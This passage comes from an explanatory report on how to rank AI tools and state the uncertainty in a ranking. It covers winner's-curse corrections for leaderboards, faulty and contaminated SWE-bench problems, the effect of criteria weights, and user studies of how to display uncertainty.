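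To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They ranked the models and calculated the adjustment on one half, then scored the same models on the other. Before adjustment, the winner's score was too high by an average of 2.38 points across the 14 benchmarks. Adjustment cut this average error by about 70%, to 0.73 points, and cut the errors for second to fifth place by roughly half. Inflation is about 1.4 times as large on half a benchmark as on a whole one, so the error on the published lists would be smaller than 2.38 points.

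In 100 simulated leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, with known true scores, the correction reduced the winner's average inflation from 1.41 points to 0.21. The typical error on a single leaderboard fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes most of the average inflation but not the luck that varies between leaderboards. A corrected score therefore still needs an uncertainty interval.

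The method can also subtract too much. In a simulation of two models with a true gap of ten points, the winner's score had almost no inflation, but the method still subtracted about 0.18 points. With much smaller draws, it subtracted 0.82. Smaller draws work better when many models are tied and worse when they are well separated, and nobody knows in advance which is the case. Berman and colleagues likewise found that results depended on the size of the draws, and they note that no theory gives the best size. A designer who uses this method should fix the draw size, $m$, before seeing the scores.

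The adjustment corrects only for luck in the selection of tasks. It can't detect faulty test problems, answers that appeared in a model's training data, or a developer who submitted many versions and published the best.

### When a model evaluates its own recommendations

The winner's curse can be much larger when a system recommends a different option for each person. For example, software that assigns refugees to cities uses past records to predict each refugee's chance of finding work in each city, then recommends the city with the highest prediction, subject to the places available. In effect, it makes a separate ranked list for every refugee, and the prediction at the top of each list is likely to be too high. If the developers add up those same predictions to estimate how many more refugees will find work, their estimate will include the errors from all the lists.

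*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) identifies 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model from data, used it to improve a decision and reported the gain. Of these, 53 calculated the gain from a model's predictions rather than observed outcomes, and 35 used exactly the same model to choose the decisions and evaluate them. This exposed the papers to the problem but doesn't prove that each reported gain was false.

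The researchers simulated refugee matching in a world where no assignment could do better than a random one, to see how large a false gain could be. Using a published matching method and its usual evaluation, they found an apparent employment gain of around 60%. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22% to 75%.

One way to correct the score is to split the data, using one half to train the model that chooses and the other half to train a second model that evaluates the choice. This removes errors due to chance, because chance affects the two halves differently. Bastani and colleagues show that the method can still fail, because if both models have the wrong functional form, they make the same error.

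Their proof uses a single quantity that the decision-maker can set anywhere from 0 to 1, such as the size of a discount. Suppose the benefit rises steadily to 100 at a setting of 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. A straight line fits this very well over most of the range, with a typical error of about 6. But the line keeps rising, so the model recommends a setting of 1 and predicts a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is zero. A second model trained on other data would produce the same line and appear to confirm the prediction, however much data there was.

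The researchers acknowledge that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice, but they argue that real problems leave more room for error, because a model must make predictions for many combinations of person and option that rarely occur in the data. More flexible models don't remove the risk. To avoid fitting noise, they pull their predictions towards a default where data are scarce, which introduces errors that software searching for the highest prediction can also exploit.

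A safer evaluation uses observed outcomes. If past assignments were random, with known probabilities, researchers can take a separate set of records and find the people whose actual assignment matches the new recommendation. They then average those people's outcomes, giving more weight to people whose assignment was less likely, a method called inverse probability weighting. It doesn't require a model to predict what would have happened, but its estimates can be very imprecise when there are many options, because few people will have received the recommended one.

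Bastani and colleagues sent their criticism to two groups that had developed refugee matching methods. One group then produced estimates that don't depend on a model, and Bastani and colleagues say these estimates rigorously establish gains. The matching may therefore work, even though the original evaluation could not have shown it.

The letter test avoids this problem because all six tools sorted all 200 letters, so the assistant never had to predict a missing result. The problem would arise if the assistant offered to use a model to predict which tool would do best on each letter, send the letter to that tool, and quote the model's prediction of the overall score. The office should then ask what share of new letters the combined system sorted correctly.

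## Stating where the ranking applies and where it does not

Even with a corrected score and a proper interval for A, the office has learned only about letters like the 200 in the test. The interval accounts only for random sampling. Testing 20,000 letters of the same kind would narrow it to half a point on either side, but it still wouldn't account for wrong labels or a change in the post the office receives.

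The designer therefore has to state the limits of use in words, and needs evidence for each one.

| Possible problem | Question to ask | Evidence that answers it | Sentence for the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other kinds of case | Are my letters like those in the test? | The number of test letters of each kind, and each tool's score on them | "We tested 180 English letters and 20 Spanish ones, all typed." |
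| A poor measure of success | Does a higher score mean better results for me? | A review of some outputs by people who do the work | "The score counts letters sent to the right department. It ignores how urgent they were." |
| Wrong labels | Who decided the right answers? | A second person's labels for the same letters, made independently | "One clerk labelled the letters, and nobody has checked the labels." |
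| Options never considered | What is missing from the list? | A record of every option considered, and a score for the current method | "We compared six tools. We did not test your own clerks." |
| Changes since the test | Is this still the same tool and the same post? | The test date, the version numbers and a recent spot check | "We tested these versions in March. Test again after any update." |

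A general warning is much less useful than a specific one. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs AI benchmarks and collects results, tells readers that its data "may not always generalize to other contexts or use cases". That is true of every test, so the warning gives readers no way to tell whether their own case is affected.

### A different mix of letters

Suppose the office passes the list to a branch where 30% of the post is in Spanish. Only 10% of the test letters were Spanish, and tool A did badly on them. The branch can estimate each tool's score on its own post by weighting the scores for each kind of letter:

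$$\text{expected score} = \sum_k w_k\,p_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the share of the branch's letters that are of kind $k$, and $p_k$ is the tool's score on that kind.

| Tool | English letters correct | Spanish letters correct | Expected score, 10% Spanish | Expected score, 30% Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 156 of 180 (86.7%) | 12 of 20 (60%) | 84.0% | 78.7% |
| B | 150 of 180 (83.3%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 82.5% | 80.8% |

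B ranks above A once Spanish letters make up more than about 18% of the post. But the branch shouldn't conclude that B is better, because the test included only 20 Spanish letters. A's standard error on those letters is 11 points. Suppose A alone was right on one of them and B alone on four. If the tools were equally good at Spanish, a split at least that uneven would happen three times in eight. For the branch's mix of post, the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 5 points in A's favor to about 9 points in B's.

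The message for the branch should therefore be "We don't know which of these tools is better for your post." Replacing "A is best" with "B is best" would repeat the original mistake with less data.

The weighting also assumes that a tool does as well on the branch's Spanish letters as on the Spanish letters in the test, which may be false if the two sets are about different topics.

A ranking can change with the mix of cases used to produce it. *AcuityBench* (2026) tests how well AI models judge the urgency of medical cases from four sources. Removing one source moved a model by up to five places, while removing either of two others moved no model by more than one. Individual scores changed by up to 13.5 percentage points. The best and worst models kept their positions throughout, so a hospital choosing between models in the middle of the list would have the most reason to ask where the cases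 came from.

### Precise scores on faulty problems

Faulty tests and problem descriptions are a bigger problem than luck for SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software problems whose top score needed a correction of 0.9 points for luck. A model passes a problem if its code passes a set of automated tests, so those tests serve the same purpose as the labels in the letter example. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 of them (59.4%).

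The most common fault, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the problem correctly but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description.

OpenAI gives 80.9% as the best score at the time. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 3.4 points on either side, but it assumes that all 500 problems are fair. The 82 faulty problems make up 16% of the benchmark, and a model that solved everything else and none of these would score 83.6%. The 59.4% fault rate among audited problems doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its model often failed. But it didn't audit the other 362, so at least 16% of the benchmark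 is faulty if the reviewers were right.

Some models had also seen the answers. Every model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and its reasoning on one of them drew on the release notes of a later version of the software. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the top score rose over the previous six months. Two models that score a point apart may differ mainly in what they saw during training, although this doesn't prove that memory caused the rise.

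Epoch AI had earlier expressed confidence that only 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed, which looks too low given the audit. Its *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but gives no reason and still quotes the old estimate. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is compatible with the audit. It includes a small check of rejected solutions, in which the automated tests had turned down valid work on only one of 27 issues. That sample wasn't random, and with so few issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. METR was also counting valid solutions that the tests had rejected, whereas OpenAI counted problems whose tests or descriptions were defective.

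Changing to another benchmark did not solve the problem. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate was 80.3%, so at least one model must have passed some broken tasks. This is possible partly because some tests accepted incomplete solutions.

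The overconfident coding agents described earlier were working on SWE-bench Pro, so some of their "failed" patches may have been correct. But even if every broken task had rejected a correct patch, GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate would have been about 65% instead of 35%, still below its average estimate of 73%.

In the letter test, two wrong labels could change the winner. A alone matched the label on 12 letters. If the clerk had mislabelled two of these and B had chosen the right department, B would lead by 167 to 166. The office can check this with little work by having a second person relabel the 21 letters that only one tool got right, plus any that the two tools got wrong in different ways, without seeing the first labels. Relabelling the other letters can't change the gap, because both tools chose the same department for each of them. For larger tests, software can help find suspect labels.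 Stanford (2025) describes a method that flags doubtful questions for human review, and 84% of those it flagged across nine AI benchmarks had demonstrable flaws.

### When the score measures the wrong thing

A test with perfect labels can still measure something other than what the user wants. METR asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified problems. They would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of a set of human-written solutions that the projects had adopted, so METR adjusted for their inconsistency. After this adjustment, the models' scores were still 24 points lower on average under maintainer review than under the automated tests.

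Changing the measure may also have altered the ranking. METR estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model completes 50% of the time.

| Model | Time horizon by automated tests | Time horizon by maintainer review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
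| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |

Under review, GPT-5 drops from second place to joint last. METR warns that these estimates are unstable because the problems cover a narrow range of lengths, so the exact order means little. It does separately report that GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than the Claude models'. Unlike human programmers, the models had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the review doesn't show the limit of what they could do.

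The office could run a similar check by asking the clerks who receive the letters to review a sample of each tool's mistakes. The score counts a complaint that reaches the wrong desk a day late the same as a court summons that does, although the mistake matters more for the summons.

### Missing options and later changes

First place means only that A did best among the tools the assistant tested. If the assistant considered only products with a free trial, it may have left out a better one. The current method is the most important option to include, because keeping the clerks may be better than buying any of the six tools.

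A ranking can also go out of date, or describe a tool that differs from the one the user will have. The Decoder reports that one model's score on the same test varied between 74% and 80% depending on the settings, and that changing the software around an AI agent can shift SWE-bench Verified scores by up to about 11 points. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its own version of that software and retested the key models, and their scores rose significantly. Its default chart now leaves out the older results. A company that sells a ranking should also leave out older results by default when it changes its test.

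The office can't retest everything each month, but it can check a few new letters. With 50 letters, A's score would have to fall by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. A monthly check of this size would catch a failed update but not a slow decline.

### How weights can decide the winner

Many ranked lists combine several criteria into one score, and someone has to choose the weights. Suppose the assistant adds price to the letter test. It gives B 100 points for price and gives A, which costs twice as much, 50. If price has weight $w$ and accuracy has weight $1 - w$, A's total is $84 - 34w$ and B's is $82.5 + 17.5w$. A comes first only if price counts for less than 3% of the total.

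This threshold depends on how the assistant converts prices into points. Suppose A costs 10% of the office's budget and B costs 5%, and the assistant scores each tool by the percentage of the budget left over. A gets 90 points and B gets 95, and A stays first until the weight on price reaches 23%. Neither scale is wrong, so a disclosure that gives only the weights is incomplete. For two tools and two criteria, the office would be better off seeing accuracy and price side by side, without a total score.

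*BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) tested how weights affected the Open LLM Leaderboard, which combined six test scores for each of 4,576 AI models. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, the leader under equal weights lost first place in 38% of them, and 23 different models came first at least once. Some of these weightings were extreme, and when the weights stayed close to equal, the leader changed in only 12% of cases. But the overall leader came 441st on the mathematics test, so it would have been a poor choice for a user who cared mainly about mathematics.

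The choice of criteria also affects how much weight each ability gets. Two of the six tests ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.96, so weighting all six equally meant counting largely the same ability twice. When Sha and Zhao removed one of the two, the top-ranked model fell to fourth.

No weighting works well when two criteria pull in opposite directions. Sha and Zhao prove that if two standardised scores have correlation $\rho$, a weighted total can't have a correlation with both of them higher than

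$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

A total score that works for the full list of models may work poorly for a user's shortlist. Across all 4,576 models, the mathematics test and a reasoning test were positively correlated, but among 188 mostly well-known models the correlation was −0.64. At that correlation, no single total can have a correlation above about 0.42 with both tests.

Other rankings are less sensitive to the choice of weights. In *StoreBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that run online shops, the top four models and the last kept their places under three weightings, and only close neighbours in the middle swapped. In *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which measures how far a prompt changes the register a model writes in, the same four models led under every rule tried, but the paper describes the order within the top three as an artefact of the weights. This is the right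 kind of disclosure because users can see from it which part of the ranking to rely on. A designer can provide this information by recalculating the ranking under several defensible weightings and reporting the smallest change in weights that would replace the leader.

### Missing or doubtful inputs

Some limits depend on what the user tells the system. The branch manager may know only that between 10% and 25% of the post is in Spanish. At 10%, A's estimated lead is 1.5 points. At 25%, B is ahead by about the same amount. The assistant should try both ends of the range and report that the ranking depends on this figure, which the manager could find by counting a week's post. If the order were the same across the range, the assistant would not need to mention the uncertainty.

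When an input is missing, the system has to fill it in, ignore it or penalise the option, and each choice can affect the order. *CogArena* (2026) ranks AI agents on behavioural experiments, but some sessions produced nothing measurable. When the researchers averaged over all sessions, the order was the same under four weightings, but ranks two to four changed when they left out the unmeasurable sessions. They report the share of usable sessions beside each score, so readers can see where missing data matters.

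A designer could also reduce the influence of doubtful inputs instead of drawing attention to them. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) compared these approaches in an experiment where 131 online workers accepted or rejected wines using a system that predicted quality from five chemical readings. Two of the readings were uncertain, and all participants could see this as well as the uncertainty of the predicted score. Most versions of the system also showed how much each reading had contributed to the prediction.

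When shown only the contributions, people made 12.6 correct decisions out of 15. Adding the uncertainty of each contribution did not significantly change the number of correct decisions (12.0), but people took three seconds longer over each wine. A third version shrank the contributions of the uncertain readings and shifted the difference to the others. It raised the number of correct decisions to 13.9, and people also trusted the system more.

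This result gives only limited support for suppression, because the researchers chose only wines for which the system's prediction fell on the correct side of the line between accepting and rejecting. Anyone who copied the system would have been right every time, so any design that made people follow it more closely would have seemed to improve their decisions. With wrong predictions, the same design might have increased over-reliance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they left inappropriate trust for later work.

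The result suggests that breaking uncertainty into parts can confuse people. In interviews, one participant widened his own margin of error after seeing the uncertainty of each contribution, although the total uncertainty had not changed. For a ranking, it is probably enough to name the doubtful input and report whether it could change the order.

### When to decline to rank

If the data can't separate some of the options, the system can show them as an unordered group. *Label Ranking with Abstention* (2011) describes software that can leave some pairs unordered while ordering others, provided the order it gives is consistent. If it places one option above a second and the second above a third, it must also place the first above the third. In the letter test, such a system could place A above E and F and leave A, B, C and D unordered.

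Dividing this ranking into numbered tiers may create arbitrary boundaries. The test separates A from E but not A from D, and it probably can't separate D from E, since D is only 4.5 points ahead. D could therefore share a tier with either A or E. *Ranking with Ties based on Noisy Performance Data* (2024) treats cases like this as having more than one valid ranking. The assistant can avoid the problem by describing the leading group as the tools not clearly worse than A, without implying that each is clearly better than E.

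A system should withhold the ranking completely when its evidence isn't relevant to the user's case. This would apply if the branch's letters were all handwritten, if the score left out what the user cares about most, or if reasonable weights gave opposite answers and the user hadn't chosen between them.

The assistant should still rank the tools when the only problem is sampling error. The office must buy something, and without a ranking it may go by the best-known brand, which is worse than weak evidence. If A and B cost the same and the test letters resemble the office's own, A is the better bet, and the assistant should say so while adding that the lead is small. But the need to choose doesn't justify using the ranking when the cases differ in kind, because the test may favour the wrong tool. The original list puts A ahead, while the little evidence about the branch's own mix of letters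 favours B.

Without ranking the tools, the assistant can still help the branch by listing them with their prices. It can also explain that a test with about 80 Spanish letters, 60 more than the first test had, would have an 80% chance of showing which tool handles Spanish better if the true gap is 15 points. People may prefer whichever tool is listed first, even when the order is random, so the assistant should sort the tools by something the user can see, such as price, and put "Sorted by price, not by quality" above the list.

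## Which ways of showing uncertainty help users decide

Even when the assistant is right to rank the tools, it has to tell the office how uncertain A's lead over B is. It can use the results from the 200 letters to show this uncertainty in several ways, but users can misread all of them.

| Format | In the letter test | What the office can read off | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "There is a 74% chance that A is better than B." | How sure to be about one comparison | A sorts 74% of letters correctly |
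| Frequency statement | "In 100 repeats of the test, B would beat A about 29 times." | How often the order would change | A gets 29 letters in 100 wrong |
| Interval | "A is between 3 points worse and 6 points better than B." | How large the gap could be in either direction | If drawn as a band, uncertainty is greatest where the band is highest, not where it is widest |
| Distribution plot | A curve or rows of dots over the possible gaps | Which gaps are more likely than others | The marked average is the answer and the spread can be ignored |
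| Rank interval | "A: 1st to 4th" | Which positions the data can't exclude | A is equally likely to hold each of the four |
| Leading group | "A, B, C and D are too close to separate." | Which tools to compare on price or other grounds | The four tools are equally good |
| Words | "A is probably better than B." | The direction, and roughly how strong the evidence is | A chance much higher or lower than the writer meant |

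The 74% figure depends on the same assumptions as the earlier estimates of how far A might fall short. Only the misreading about bands comes from an experiment, which is described below; the others are risks that follow from the format.

### Small gains in accuracy

In two controlled experiments, people made more accurate decisions when they could see how uncertain a model was. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (*Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, 2023) gave 445 online participants short descriptions of people and asked them to predict one of two outcomes, such as whether a student would pass or fail a class. One group had no help, another saw a model's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Everyone made 40 decisions and learned after each one whether it was right.

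Most of the improvement in accuracy came from the prediction itself. Adding the uncertainty raised accuracy a little further (p = 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). Participants' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. However, the researchers had checked the quality of their uncertainty estimates against the correct answers before showing them to anyone. A working system can't do that for new cases, so its estimates may be less helpful.

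Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 online participants to identify plants and animals in 32 photographs, first alone and then with six possible labels ranked by an AI system. About half of them also saw the probability that each label was right, as a number and a coloured bar. Participants who saw only the ranked labels got 52% of the photographs right, and those who also saw the probabilities got 57%. Most of the gain was on plants, which participants knew less about. Average confidence was almost the same in both groups (56% and 58%), so the probabilities reduced overconfidence by raising accuracy.

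Yet in both experiments, most people would have done at least as well by copying the system's answers. In the photograph experiment, the system's first label was right 59% of the time, slightly more often than either group was. In Marusich and colleagues' experiment, seven of the 148 people who saw the model's uncertainty were more accurate than the model, compared with two of the 150 who saw only its predictions. That difference could easily be due to chance.

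If being wrong is equally bad for every answer and the user knows nothing that the system doesn't, the best choice is the top-ranked option, whether its probability is 30% or 90%. Uncertainty information can then improve accuracy only by discouraging users from wrongly overruling the system. To do better than the system, users need knowledge it lacks that they can apply when it is uncertain.

Earlier research fits this account. Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, in which confidence scores helped people judge when to trust a model but improved decisions only if those people knew enough to complement the model. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* (Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which confidence percentages had little effect on reliance when people also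 knew the model's overall accuracy.

The office's choice is different because A costs more than B. Uncertainty about A's lead therefore affects whether A is worth its price, even if nobody in the office knows anything about software. The closest experiments are games in which decisions have costs, and *When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) summarises two of them. In one, participants used a snow forecast to decide when to salt roads. Error bars increased their profit, but adding explicit probabilities brought no further improvement. In the other, a farming game, people earned more when they saw the uncertainty in the weather forecast, and they did best with a simpler picture than the full distribution.

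### Percentages, frequencies and words

*Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models* (Zukerman and Maruf, 2024) compares giving an AI's confidence as a percentage alone with adding a frequency. In the study, 86 people imagined living in a retirement village where an AI predicts each resident's risk of heart disease. They rated how likely they were to accept each prediction, on a seven-point scale, before and after reading how confident the AI was. One group read only a percentage, such as 90%. A second group also read that the AI had been right about 180 of 200 similar residents, and a third saw both versions in turn.

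In the two groups that each saw only one version, the formats had almost the same effect on acceptance. The level of confidence mattered more than the format. A figure of 90% raised acceptance by about half a point, while 65%, though well above chance, lowered it by about a quarter of a point. A figure such as 74% might likewise discourage some people from choosing tool A, even if it is the better choice.

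Asked which version would help them make a better decision, people who saw both chose the frequency in 90 of 116 responses and the plain percentage in 10. But the frequency version always came second and also included the percentage, so people may have been choosing the fuller statement. Zukerman and Maruf measured acceptance and opinions, not whether anyone made better decisions.

Reviews of other work also leave open whether expressing uncertainty as frequencies helps users. Markus and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive and cite a 2024 experiment on skin cancer screening by Cao, Liu and Huang. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, cite the same experiment as showing that frequencies helped users rely on the model more appropriately.

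One practical advantage of using a frequency in a ranking is that it can include the number of cases, as in "168 of 200 letters" rather than "84%". Zukerman and Maruf found some sign that people use this number. Among those who saw only the frequency version, a frequency based on 200 residents raised acceptance by 0.43 points, and one based on 20 lowered it by 0.23.

The design allows another explanation. To avoid tiring people, the researchers used four scenarios instead of eight, so the larger number always came with either a 90% warning of heart disease or a 65% all-clear, and the smaller number with a 65% warning or a 90% all-clear. If people give more weight to the confidence figure when the news is bad, that alone could produce the difference. The effect was also much smaller, and not statistically significant, among people who had already seen the plain percentage.

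The evidence on words such as "likely" comes from research on medical risk. According to Zukerman and Maruf, Vromans and colleagues (2020) found that when patients read about risks in words alone, they judged a risk tailored to them to be higher, and less accurate, than a general one. The difference disappeared when the words came with numbers. Patients may also understand a term such as "common" differently from the doctors who use it. These findings favour using words and numbers together, as in "A is probably better than B (about a 74% chance)", over using either alone, although none of these studies involved rankings.

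### How nurses read an uncertainty band

Rollwagen and colleagues tested intervals with people who might use them at work. They built a prototype that forecasts how much care a hospital ward will need and how many staff will be absent, then asked 16 hospital professionals to try it. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants and four were nurses. Each used three versions of the forecast:

- One showed a single line.
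- Another added a shaded band for the 95% interval, and a note explaining that a wider band meant a more uncertain forecast.
- The last kept the band and added a comparison of the previous month's forecasts with what had happened.

Participants could read the forecasts reasonably well but not the uncertainty. When asked which days were the most uncertain, they often picked the days when the band was highest rather than widest. They made this mistake even after reading the note. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1, giving credit for correct days and deducting it for wrong ones. With the band, the average score was 0.94 for identifying days that needed action, but 0.38 for the least uncertain days and 0.31 for the most uncertain.

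Some participants who understood the band didn't know what to do about it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" But another participant said high uncertainty about absences would prompt them to plan for spare staff. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend building suggestions like this into the display, but they haven't tested it.

Participants were also less confident in their decisions with the band. Their confidence averaged 5.00 on a seven-point scale with the line alone, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with the band and the past results. Only the difference between the first two was statistically significant. Practice may explain why confidence partly recovered with the past results, because everyone used that version last and one participant reported feeling more confident by the third attempt.

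The study's published eye-tracking results come from a separate task, in which the system suggested six changes to a staff rota. When the suggestions came with reasons, participants spent a larger share of their viewing time on the suggestions and a smaller share on the rota (median 63.5%, compared with 71.2% without reasons). They accepted about the same number of suggestions either way. Rollwagen and colleagues interpret this as people taking reassurance from the reasons instead of checking the rota. That may be right, but participants may also have looked at the suggestions for longer because there was more text to read.

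### Curves and dots

A distribution plot contains more information than an interval because it shows which values are most likely. McGrath and colleagues tested whether people use that information. They asked 95 participants, mainly students and researchers, to estimate apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and then to revise each estimate after seeing a model's prediction. Some participants saw only the prediction, while others also saw one of four distribution curves, which were narrow, wide, lopsided or split into two peaks.

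People's revised rent estimates were, on average, at least as close to the model's prediction with every type of curve as with no curve. The estimates stayed close even when the curve had two peaks and the model gave very little probability to the predicted rent. The overall difference between the groups was only marginal (p = 0.07), so this is weak evidence that curves persuade people to agree with the model. The safer conclusion is that wide curves didn't make people more cautious.

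Agreeing with the model may have been reasonable. If a curve is wide but symmetrical, its centre is still the best single guess for someone with no other information. The study can't show whether people agreed too much, because the researchers drew the curves by hand and based the bonus on how close people came to the model's own predictions.

The style of plot may matter less than designers suppose. In a second experiment, with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared a needle on a scale with a plot made of dots, and a single number for uncertainty with a full distribution. Neither choice had a significant effect on accuracy or on how well confidence matched it. The experiment had no group without uncertainty information, so it can't show whether any of the four displays helped, although Marusich and colleagues conclude that they all do.

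McGrath and colleagues cite one result in favour of dots, from a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues on catching buses. The experiment tested several plots, and people performed most consistently with one in which each dot stands for an equal share of the probability. Those participants had many chances to learn from the results, unlike an office that buys software once every few years.

### When lower confidence is an improvement

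The fall in the nurses' confidence would be welcome if they had been too confident before. Overconfidence is the difference between how sure people are and how often they are right:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Suppose the office sees A at the top of the list and feels 95% sure that it is better than B. The data support about 74%, so a display that lowers the office's confidence to that level helps. If the display lowers it to 50%, the office will ignore the little information that the test provides. A page of wide bands could also do harm by making the office doubt that A is better than F, which is almost certainly true.

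Rollwagen and colleagues' results don't show which of these happened. Participants were less confident with the band, but their performance hardly changed. On the three questions they answered with every version, they averaged 0.81 with the line alone and 0.79 with the band. Confidence didn't significantly predict performance. But the researchers drew the bands by hand, and the questions tested whether people could read a chart, not whether they planned enough staff, so the results can't establish how confident participants should have been. Since many of them misread the band, some of the lost confidence was probably confusion.

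The photograph experiment is more informative because its researchers asked for confidence on a scale they could convert to percentages. For animals, the probabilities tended to raise the confidence of people who said they knew little about animals and lower that of people who said they knew a lot. This brought both groups' confidence closer to their accuracy, which depended little on how much they claimed to know. A designer who measures only average confidence would miss such an effect because the two changes partly cancel out.

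### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Companies may worry that users will lose trust in a system that shows uncertainty. This worry has some basis, since Vasudevanallur Subramanian and colleagues note that people often trust human experts less when the experts express uncertainty about a prediction.

In their own experiment, however, participants rated the system's trustworthiness at 3.5 out of 5 with or without the probabilities. Given the size of the groups, showing the probabilities is unlikely to have lowered the rating by more than about 0.4 points. In the nursing study, trust scores were 4.97 with the line alone and 4.80 with the band. The difference was not significant, but a study of 16 people could easily miss a moderate one. Participants in that study lost confidence in their own decisions, but not clearly in the system.

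Numerical ranges around an estimate can also increase trust, but a 2017 experiment by Zhou and colleagues, described by McGrath and colleagues, found this effect only when the task placed few other demands on people's attention. People also say they want the information. In Zukerman and Maruf's study, participants in the two groups that saw a single format agreed in 192 of 228 responses that it would help them decide better whether to accept the prediction.

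The likely exception is a system that reports high uncertainty. Markus and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Lim and Dey, in which showing high uncertainty in a model's inputs significantly reduced trust. Very wide ranges might have the same effect, as in the hypothetical breast cancer staging tool that doctors always overrode. This is an inference, because none of these experiments reports how trust changes as a numerical range gets wider. McGrath and colleagues varied the width of their curves but report trust only in relation to how far people revised their estimates.

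Even if a very wide range lowers users' trust, that isn't a reason to hide it, because users who trust the system less have probably understood how uncertain its ranking is. The designer can collect more data, or explain which comparisons are still clear, such as the one between A and F.

### Numbers or traffic lights in a ranked list

Markus and colleagues compared two ways of showing uncertainty in a ranked list. Their 104 participants, about half of them students, acted as customer service staff at a company that sells Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten e-mails, an AI ranked eight prepared replies by how well they matched. One group saw a decimal score beside each reply and the other saw a traffic light. The researchers told everyone that the first-ranked reply was right 80% of the time. For two of the e-mails, the right reply was ranked second.

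| E-mail | Scores of first and second replies | Traffic lights | Right with decimals | Right with traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50 and 0.24 | Yellow and red | 51 of 53 (96%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Ninth | 0.57 and 0.43 | Yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 (66%) | 45 of 51 (88%) |

People did better with decimals on the sixth e-mail and with traffic lights on the ninth. Markus and colleagues suggest that the red light put people off the right reply to the sixth, while the two yellow lights for the ninth showed them that either reply might fit. Decimals always give one reply a higher number. Over both e-mails, people chose the right reply 81% of the time with decimals and 86% with traffic lights.

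These results need some caution. The decimals can't have led people to the right reply to the sixth e-mail, because the wrong reply's decimal was twice as large. Nearly everyone must have worked it out by reading the e-mail. The two formats also differed significantly on an e-mail for which the AI was right, and the researchers can't explain why. They tested nine e-mails separately, and no difference would remain significant after the standard correction for nine tests. The experiment had no group without uncertainty information, so it can't show whether either format helped.

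The explanation for the ninth e-mail is still plausible, and it applies to the letter test. With scores of 84.0% and 82.5%, the office always has a larger number to choose, while a shared colour would indicate that A and B are close. But a colour with a fixed cut-off can also separate near-equals: if green meant 83% or more, A would be green and B yellow. A leading group avoids this problem because it depends on how uncertain the gap is, although membership in the group can also be a close call, as it was for E.

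### A short summary or the exact figures

The assistant could give the office the main point ("A is ahead, but B may be just as good") or the exact gap with its interval. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (Quan and Chin, 2026) compared similar levels of detail. In two experiments with 54 people each, participants uncovered facts about two options one at a time and stopped when they felt ready to choose. Some had an AI assistant that summarised their notes, giving either the gist (the main difference between the options) or an exact version that kept the details.

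In the second experiment, people with the assistant chose the better option more often than people without it. The gist and the exact version led to equally good choices overall, but the gist led to better choices when the facts came in random order. Participants also felt more confident with the gist, which isn't necessarily an advantage. The first experiment found no significant difference in accuracy between the two versions.

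People who used the assistant uncovered about nine more facts and lost three points for each, or about 28 points in total. Their accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points, which gained them only about nine points on average, since a right choice earned 50. They therefore decided more accurately but ended with fewer points, unless they made up the difference through another, smaller bonus for spotting the most important facts.

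These summaries covered what participants had already found, not how uncertain it was. The experiments are only weak evidence that a ranking should present the main point first and put the exact figures where users can find them.

### Little evidence on uncertain ranks

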